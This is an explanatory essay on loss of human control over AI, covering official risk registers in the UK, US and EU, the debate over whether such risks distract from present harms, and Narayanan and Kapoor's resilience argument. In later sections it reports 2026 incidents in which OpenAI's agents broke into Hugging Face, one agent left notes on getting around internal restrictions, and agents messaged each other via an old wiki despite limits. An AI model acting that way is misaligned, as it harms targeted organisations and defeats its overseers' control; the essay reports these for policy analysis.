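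A town whose groundwater is dropping slowly loses little by waiting a few years for better measurements, because it can turn off its pumps whenever it chooses. Waiting would be much riskier if the falling water also gradually jammed the pumps' switches. Kulveit and colleagues fear a process like this, in which people lose the skills, income and political influence they would need to change course. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for effects that are easy to see and reverse, such as a badly designed benefits system, and weakest for changes that remove people who know how to do the work without AI.

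This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's development, people can shape it easily but know little about its effects. Later they know the effects, but the technology is so established that changing it is difficult and expensive. For example, a city could have planned around cars quite cheaply in 1900, but hardly anyone then could foresee motorways and their junctions.

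One way to ease the dilemma is to find long-term effects earlier. Fröhling and colleagues tried this by having language models work through a futures wheel. They chose four uses of AI at different stages: a companion chatbot, already in wide use; an AI toy; the griefbot; and a "death app" for arranging one's own death, which existed only as a concept. They ran the simulation 30 times for each use. This produced between 86 and 110 consequences per use, which they condensed to between 27 and 47 separate risks. Across the four uses, 103 risks counted as systemic.

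Human participants, some of whom could ask an AI for suggestions, came up with 13 to 33 risks per use. In one of the human sets, only 24% of the risks were systemic. But seven senior specialists who reviewed 85 risks from the simulation added 19 that it had missed.

The experiment shows that language models can help people look further ahead, but not whether the resulting predictions are accurate. Experts rated how likely and serious the effects seemed, and nobody knows yet which will occur. All four uses in the experiment also concern personal support, while gradual loss of control would depend more on what happens in companies, courts and ministries.

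Any such warning has to come early enough, and "slow" may no longer mean decades. Kulveit and colleagues call a loss of control "gradual" if it requires neither a sudden leap in AI's abilities nor a coordinated plan by AI to take over, and they set no minimum number of years. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is far above the median in any large survey, but it illustrates how a gradual process could take less than two decades.

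AI's abilities now change within months, while organisations usually change more slowly. A hospital has to sign contracts, train staff and satisfy regulators before it lets AI schedule operations. This delay gives people some time to correct course. But once the hospital has switched, the supplier can replace the AI model with a more capable one overnight, and staff may start to trust it with more decisions without anyone approving the change.

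Lawmaking is slow as well. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely covered.

If gradual loss of control took ten years instead of 50, discounting would hardly matter, since at a 3.5% discount rate harm in ten years counts for 71% of the same harm today. An official who looked only two years ahead would still find nothing to report for most of the decade. The town in the example could dig deeper wells in its last two years, but a country would have to use that time to retrain the people whose work it had handed to machines, and to persuade voters, companies and its own ministries that those workers were needed again.

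## Do governments include it in their official risk assessments?

Official documents in the UK, the US and the EU mention loss of human control or a similar risk. In the UK, it appears in an AI risk register, but apparently not in the main public list of national emergencies. The British government keeps separate lists for emergencies, slow-moving risks and AI, so a risk can be missing from one list because officials have put it on another.

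### The list of emergencies

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, on 14 July 2026. It has 95 entries, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* website says that to qualify, a risk must have a substantial impact on the country's safety, security or critical systems and be "acute", meaning a distinct event that calls for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack.

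Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. The likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. They cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because such threats can change much faster. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and international order. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes.

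A low probability alone would not keep loss of control off this register. The government includes a national power outage, for example, although it considers one unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. On the register, 0.08% would be in the lowest likelihood band, and 1% would be on the border between the second and third.

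The bigger obstacle is that the government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, its term for a slow one, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Otherwise, AI appears in the guide mainly as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 edition added several risks, including cyberattacks on water and police systems, interference in elections and other democratic processes, and "digital resilience failure" (Cabinet Office, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report*, 2026; Defence Online, 2026). None of the additions is loss of control over AI. The classified assessment may contain more, since the government doesn't publish some highly sensitive risks.

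The register came out two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, so it could not reflect the incident. A later edition might, since the government added "digital resilience failure" after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in July 2024.

Officials would first have to decide whether such an incident was malicious. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, which suggests an accident, but the agents did carry out a cyberattack. The choice affects the score because likelihood is assessed over two years for malicious risks and five years for non-malicious ones. If the chance of a serious incident of this kind were 0.3% a year, it would be about 0.6% over two years, which is in the second likelihood band, and about 1.5% over five years, which is in the third.

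### The list of slow risks

The UK Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the 2023 register to make it as useful as possible to people who deal with emergencies. It said these risks needed a separate process, which the government was setting up. That process led to the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 risks, including climate change, plant pests and skills shortages.

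None of the 26 risks has a likelihood score. The government argues that conventional assessments based on probability work less well for systemic, long-lasting risks. Officials instead reviewed research, used scenarios and workshops to explore possible futures, and mapped how the risks affect one another. They suggest that readers combine several risks, perhaps at random, and use a futures wheel to trace the consequences over 20 years or more. This is much like the Joint Research Centre's method for *Risks on the Horizon*.

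The four-page entry for AI, "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", doesn't mention loss of control, though its title could easily cover it. It discusses biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses, energy use and a possible AI arms race. The closest it comes is a remark that AI may advance faster than safety measures. The chapter also gives examples of how AI could worsen other risks, including bioweapons and the power of large technology companies, but none of them involves an AI system acting against its operators' wishes.

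Parts of the argument about gradual loss of control do appear, but as separate problems. The government warns, for example, that automation could reduce income tax revenue because fewer people would have jobs. But it treats the lost revenue only as a budget problem, whereas Kulveit and colleagues see it as a threat to citizens' influence. Another chapter suggests that AI could gradually replace accountants, programmers and analysts, but does not discuss who would still be able to check the AI's work.

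Sudden loss of control fits poorly in both the government's list of chronic risks and its emergency register. If an AI system escaped and disabled several hospitals within a day, the emergency would be too sudden for the chronic list. But because the government treats AI as a chronic risk, the emergency register seems to cover such an event only through its effects, such as a cyberattack or a power failure.

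The government can reasonably argue that it prepares for consequences that many risks share, since a hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or an AI system cut the supply. Writing a separate plan for every imaginable disaster would waste time. But unlike a storm, which passes, an AI system that nobody can stop might cut the power again as soon as engineers restore it. Officials would also have to find out which company, possibly in another country, could shut the system down and whether they had the authority to order it, and a plan for storms wouldn't help them do that.

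The government has tried to connect the two lists. Whenever officials update the emergency register, the department responsible for each risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. This could bring loss of control into the entries for cyberattacks or power failures, but only if officials think of it as one of AI's effects.

### The register that does include it

In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the UK's next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, neither promised nor ruled out an entry (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes loss-of-control scenarios. He didn't say how likely or harmful the department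 thinks these scenarios are.

The department was also asked how it defines loss of control and whether other departments use the same definition. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan gave no definition in his answer, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces. He said many experts take the possibility seriously, and described research by the government's AI Security Institute into whether AI systems could evade human control and whether they tend to misbehave. He also mentioned a fund of up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow people's goals.

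The missing definition could cause practical problems. Suppose the science department counts any AI agent that breaks out of a test environment, while the Cabinet Office counts only systems that nobody can ever shut down. The science department might then report several incidents a year to colleagues who believe none has happened. Each might also assume the other has a plan for the cases in between.

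Official attitudes seem to have changed since 2023. According to a Government Office for Science paper quoted by TechRound that year, many experts considered the possible threat to humanity from advanced AI a risk "with very low likelihood". The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covered only the period to 2025, because AI was developing quickly and experts disagreed about how to measure its abilities. These were good reasons to predict cautiously, but such a short period excludes most of what people fear about loss of control.

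In January 2026, members of the House of Lords debated a warning from the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He called this a potential future risk, and the House of Lords Library described both its likelihood and its impact as uncertain.

In June, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gave officials several future scenarios to test their policies against. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), these range from slower progress than expected to a rapid advance that brings economic growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". *AI Scenarios 2030* carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy, so officials can use it to explore a dangerous future without any department having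 to prepare for one.

### Longer periods in the US and the EU

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires an assessment of risks that could set back human civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction in the next 30 years. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote the resulting report at the RAND Corporation and examined only six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

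The report's AI chapter covers how AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of critical systems. It also covers "global human disempowerment", the closest of these topics to loss of control. The report concludes that global catastrophic risk as a whole has increased in recent years and will probably keep increasing over the coming decade.

The rules Congress set are a big reason AI is prominent in this assessment. They require worldwide, civilisation-scale harm, which excludes most of the floods, strikes and outages that fill a national register. The longer period also matters, because an incident with a 0.3% chance each year has about an 8.6% chance of happening within 30 years, which would put it in the second-highest likelihood band on the British scale.

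The European Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report, which looks ahead to 2040, also covers the subject. According to *The EU's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, a summary by the digital policy project CADE, the Commission warns about the misalignment of advanced AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks, bioweapons and disinformation. It calls for systematic testing, stronger safeguards and precautionary rules for controversial technologies, including superintelligence and solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet).

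"Misalignment" is more precise than "loss of power by humans", the label in the Joint Research Centre's study a year earlier, which could also cover voting rights for animals. The term is also narrower, since it leaves out gradual loss of control to AI that does what its users want. Most of the measures that CADE describes concern developers, regulators and investors, so they are meant to prevent a loss of control more than to prepare public services for one.

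| Assessment | What it covers | Period | How it treats loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register 2026 | Emergencies with a substantial national impact | Two or five years | Apparently absent; AI is a chronic risk and makes cyberattacks worse |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | Long-term challenges | No fixed period | Absent from the general AI entry |
| UK AI risk register | All kinds of AI risk to the UK | Not stated by ministers | Named |
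| Report by Van Abel and colleagues for the US | Worldwide catastrophe or extinction | 30 years | Named as human disempowerment |
| EU Strategic Foresight Report 2025 | The EU's long-term resilience | To 2040 | Names misalignment, a possible cause |

### What the House of Lords wanted to change

The British debate about improving these lists began with Covid-19. Officials had given pandemics the highest priority and thought the UK was well prepared, but it had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A member of the House of Lords recalled in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023) that officials had said a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. By January 2023, about 211,000 had died.

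In 2021, a House of Lords committee concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that the government's system was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it", according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber attacks and severe space weather among extreme risks faced by UK*. The committee wanted the government to rely less on forecasting particular disasters and more on being ready for many kinds. Its main proposals, listed in Professional Security's *Pandemic risk report*, included an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a new Government Chief Risk Officer, to produce independent analysis of the country's preparedness. The committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, also complained that the government was too secretive to get proper criticism from outside.

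The government accepted part of this. It appointed a head of resilience, created a resilience directorate, revived a ministerial committee and promised Parliament an annual statement, but it did not set up an independent office. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one speaker welcomed the changes but asked whether the government had considered a body like the Climate Change Committee, which would have its own legal basis and report to Parliament.

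Outside review has since expanded. Expert panels with independent chairs examine the entries in the classified assessment. In December 2025, the Cabinet Office ran a trial of further panels that will examine plans for the most serious crises. It also used a "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses, to question officials about 23 kinds of emergency response. These reviews are more likely to expose a poor plan than a missing risk, because officials test the country's capabilities against scenarios they have already chosen.

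The government is also reconsidering its worst-case scenarios. Its pandemic scenario used to assume influenza, but planners now allow for all five routes of transmission. From 2027, after a review of its methods, the government may assess several scenarios for one risk. This would help with loss of control, since no single scenario can represent both an escaped AI agent that engineers stop within a week and one that survives on hidden servers for years. If officials had to choose one "reasonable" worst case, they would probably exclude the second as too extreme.

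The time periods these assessments cover have changed least. In October 2025, a parliamentarian asked how the government had considered climate tipping points, at which slow warming causes an abrupt and possibly irreversible change. In the reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025), Jarvis said that the register is for emergencies likely to occur within two to five years. Officials consider longer trends only for their effect on those emergencies. The register could therefore omit a tipping point 20 years away, as well as a point after which people can no longer take decisions back from AI.

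Warning indicators are still at the research stage. The government has commissioned a three-year programme to develop them for the collapse of ecosystems. The AI Security Institute's tests could serve as similar indicators if officials agreed in advance how to respond to each result. For example, if tests showed that a model could reliably rent servers under a false identity and copy itself to them, the Institute might have to alert emergency planners within a day. Without such an agreement, officials might not act on a worrying result.

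### Did any of this change plans or spending?

Plans for pandemics have clearly changed. The government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise and published a new preparedness strategy. According to Defence Online, about £1 billion in health protection measures supports the strategy, and a network of biosecurity centres is to receive £1.83 billion. But pandemics were already a top priority before Covid-19, and the country was still not ready. The deaths probably did more to change policy than any list of risks. The government likewise added a risk entry in response to the CrowdStrike outage.

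Such lessons would come too late if the loss of control were permanent. Smaller incidents such as the break-ins of 2026 are therefore valuable because they let officials see how a loss of control might begin while people can still stop it.

There is less sign that the separate list of slow risks, the Chronic Risks Analysis, has changed anything. The government counts it among its reforms since the Covid-19 inquiry, but that shows only that officials wrote it. The measures it lists are examples and "may not represent current government policy". For AI, they include the AI Security Institute, which already existed and so can't be a result of the analysis. It would be fair to judge the analysis by whether a department later changes a budget, a law or an emergency plan and gives the analysis as a reason. The government intends to publish a new edition before the end of this Parliament and could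 report any such changes there.

In November 2026, another House of Lords committee found the UK's emergency planning still inadequate (The National, *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*, 2026). Some of its proposals resemble those of 2021. *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026) lists a chief resilience officer at the highest level of the civil service, a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, and a legal duty on public and private organisations to run regular stress tests. The government said it would review the recommendations.

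The committee did mention AI. The National refers to "malicious AI activity", and IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* describes AI making cyber threats larger and more complex. Both descriptions sound more like criminals or hostile states using AI than like an AI system that nobody directs.

The committee's main criticism was that most plans deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and neglect crises that happen together or cause one another. This could still matter for loss of control, because an AI agent that spread through many networks could interrupt electricity, payments and hospital records on the same day. A stress test that combined these failures would be useful even if officials never agreed on how likely such an agent was, since human hackers could cause the same failures. To prepare for loss of control in particular,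 the test's organisers would have to specify that the attacker is a company's own AI system and that the company doesn't yet know how to stop it.

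## Does attention to it draw attention away from other societal risks?

Attention to loss of control apparently does not distract ordinary readers from other societal risks. In the largest experiments on the question, people who saw warnings of an AI catastrophe did not become less worried about bias or misinformation. But critics who call the subject a distraction are mostly thinking of legislation, research money and ministers' time, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test of whether it draws those away from other risks.

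### Which risks it stands beside

Whether attention to loss of control draws attention away from other risks depends on which risks it competes with, and writers on the subject have named very different ones. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. They wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". That would put AI in competition with vaccine research and arms control. The statement covers extinction from AI by any route and doesn't mention loss of control.

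The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at a British summit in November 2023, lists many more concerns. It includes fairness, privacy and bias, and among the dangers of the most capable models it mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In this list, loss of control competes for attention with other harms from AI. Governments could sign without ranking these concerns, so the declaration doesn't show which they would drop if money ran short.

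That March, the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, had called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute treated loss of control as a question of democracy, asking whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and arguing that "unelected tech leaders" must not make that decision for everyone. On this view, concentrated power is part of the same problem.

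*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI mainly as "an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society", such as inequality and weak democratic institutions. A government that accepted this view would spend much of its AI budget on a free press, fairer labour markets and other goals not usually seen as AI policy.

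### The complaint

The best-known version of the distraction argument was a reply to the pause letter. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and within days the four publicly distanced themselves from the letter. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

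Gebru and her colleagues supported some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and moved the discussion to imagined "powerful digital minds" (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

Part of this argument is that attention is scarce. A legislator who spends the morning on machines that might one day escape human control can't spend it on a benefits system that is wrongly cutting people off now.

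The other part is about responsibility, and it would hold even if attention were unlimited. Suppose an employer's software rejects disabled applicants. An official can find somebody to fine by asking who bought the software, who tested it and who profits from it, but not by asking what the AI might do next. Gebru and her colleagues wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, which all concern the people and companies responsible for a system.

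Fear of AI can also help the companies that sell it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, observed that the breach could also serve as a product demonstration, though it stressed that OpenAI had not staged the breach. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises its products.

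Some people thought it was a stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* responds by citing a Reuters report that one OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around the company's internal restrictions. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish a link to the Hugging Face attack. But a warning that helps a company's sales can still be true.

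After the events of 2026, "imagined" is no longer a good word for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, which weakens that part of the 2023 argument. But the events strengthened the argument's case for asking which corporation did what, because people at OpenAI and Anthropic set up the tests that went wrong. That question is as relevant to runaway agents as it is to hiring software.

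### What happens when people read about doom

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

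The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms before they read the headlines, which would be surprising if stories about extinction had been displacing those harms from public attention since 2023.

The experiment's design limits what can be concluded from the result. Respondents can say they are "very concerned" about both bias and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with ten hearings a year has to drop one on bias if it adds one on extinction. The experimenters also chose which headlines each person saw. Outside the experiment, editors choose, and a story about rogue machines may take the space of one about welfare software, which readers then can't react to. Reading a few headlines once is also weaker exposure than years of coverage.

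Attention was scarce at the Bletchley summit because seats were limited in a way that worry is not. Shortly before it, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in a letter to the prime minister that the people most affected by AI had been left out. To find out whether attention to loss of control generally displaces attention to other risks, researchers could count hearings, grants and regulators' investigations before and after 2023, and check whether work on present harms grew more slowly than it otherwise would have. That check is difficult because ChatGPT increased interest in every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

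Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. The study supports that conclusion for readers' worries but provides very little evidence about budgets.

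Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical interest in learning which messages work, and perhaps also in finding that some do. If they are right, people who fear loss of control would do well to talk more about present harms, which is nearly the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts.

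### How the public ranks AI

How highly the public ranks AI among risks depends heavily on whether the pollster mentions it. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that various things could cause "the end of the human race on Earth". About two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons, roughly half about a pandemic or climate change, and 46% about AI.

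Gallup instead asks an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In 2025, hardly anyone named AI or any other technology. Far more people named immigration, the economy or the quality of government.

These results are compatible, because someone can say when asked that they worry AI might end humanity, yet never think about it in daily life. Politicians who go by answers to the open-ended question have little reason to neglect other issues in favor of AI. Both results predate the break-ins of 2026, and the YouGov poll is old enough that its 46% figure may be well out of date.

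### Measures that help with both

A common reply to the distraction argument is that it matters little which risk gets attention if the same measures reduce both. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this holds for many policies, which they call "no regret" because they help however AI develops. But they also identify measures that reduce one danger and increase the other. The table, based on *AI as Normal Technology*, compares examples of both kinds.

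| Measure | If the danger is AI that nobody controls | If the danger is people using AI against others |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Reveals failures early | Reveals abuses early |
| Better security for power grids and other infrastructure | Limits what an escaped system can damage | Limits what attackers can damage |
| Licences that confine advanced AI to a few companies | Leaves fewer systems to watch | Gives those companies more power |
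| Publishing models for anyone to run | Makes a dangerous system harder to withdraw | Spreads power and helps defenders |

The distraction argument has little force for the first two rows of the table. Someone who wants AI companies to report accidents because they fear rogue agents is an ally of someone who wants the same reports as evidence of discrimination. For the last two rows, a government has to decide whether it is more afraid of AI that nobody controls or AI that a few owners control.

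In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that people with opposite views of AI agreed on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the US federal government had still taken no concrete action. If the government did not act even on measures both camps supported, disputes between them can explain only part of the neglect.

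### Why Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects will arrive over decades because companies and public bodies change slowly. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to go on increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that capability must turn into power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning its goals with people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power away from it. For example, if a payroll agent can draft payments but only an employee can send them, the agent's goals matter much less.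 Other methods include monitoring, automatic cut-offs and making actions reversible.

They also think organisations would find a badly behaved system before giving it much authority. For example, a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible would not be put in charge of the factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for with AI's help.

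This leads them to call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements effectively ruled out an impact, and they argue that research on misalignment might likewise show that the true risk is zero. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation today would reveal whether it will happen in the next decade.

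The distinction supports more research but is a weak reason to give the risk lower priority. Before the new measurements, a 2% chance of an asteroid impact in 2032 was as good a reason to prepare as a 2% chance of anything else equally destructive. Astronomers could also expect to learn years in advance whether the asteroid would hit, whereas nobody knows whether research on misalignment will resolve the uncertainty before companies build the systems in question.

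Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power are "far more important" than catastrophic risks. They reject probability estimates for AI catastrophes as groundless, but their ranking depends on believing that catastrophe is unlikely. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, which includes both preparation and later repair. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would hinder a terrorist whether the method came from a chatbot or a library. They oppose nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They think it would fail badly if a model leaked, and that widespread reliance on a few models would let a single flaw affect everybody, as happened when worms spread among computers running Microsoft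 Windows in the 2000s.

This does not mean they want research on extinction to stop. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that such threats were "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were studying them.

### Is AI normal enough for resilience to work?

The LessWrong essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow effects would not make AI a normal technology, because effects that are gradual at first may still lead to outcomes that electricity never produced. The essay nevertheless accepts that the policy conclusions may be right, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow the development of defences.

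The journalist Derek Thompson is more worried about AI that improves AI. He writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he accepts their view that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its unforeseen abilities could justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

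Their answer is mostly about whether such limits would last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the techniques for building a powerful AI model are already widely known. In May 2026 they estimated that freely downloadable models were only months behind the best. If restrictions delay the spread of such models by a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen defences. A longer delay would require controlling what people can publish and research. The US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s and later had to retreat.

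They admit that resilience has a political weakness. It requires money and coordination across agencies, schools, hospitals and power companies, while a restriction on AI companies may need only a presidential order. A government could easily praise resilience without funding it.

Resilience, however, assumes a society that can still respond. Good backups let a hospital recover from an attack on its records, but they would not help if an AI system had permanently taken over the institutions that would restore the records. Limiting damage to infrastructure could make such a takeover harder, but society would have no means of recovering from one that succeeded. The argument for resilience therefore depends on smaller failures coming first and on people reacting to them.

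### What changed in 2026

The summer's break-ins partially tested that. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed them in September in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, and admitted several mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, before anyone adopts it. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking.

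The first admission matters most for their theory, because slow adoption protects people only from systems that someone has to adopt before they can do harm. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without any customer deciding to trust them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their belief in continuity has held up, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Some agents, for example, had used an old wiki to message each other despite restrictions. This is evidence that warnings can come early. But it comes only from agents that were caught, and clumsy agents are easier to catch, so it doesn't show whether a more careful agent escaped notice.

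They now see an urgent need to prevent loss-of-control incidents, which brings them closer to the people they once argued against. The two sides still disagree, largely about method. They think known controls would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that companies would achieve more by spending extra money on controls than on alignment. They also deny that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather defend against the specific things it might do, starting with cyberattacks.

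Narayanan and Kapoor credit AI safety campaigners with keeping up the pressure on companies after the incidents, and want that pressure to lead to, among other things, legal liability for whatever a company's AI agents do. Gebru and her colleagues asked for much the same kind of accountability in 2023, and this overlap counts against the distraction argument. If a court made an AI company pay for a break-in by its agents, victims of faulty hiring software might be able to use the same principle against its maker. Liability would help less with the worst cases, since no company could pay for a permanent loss of control.
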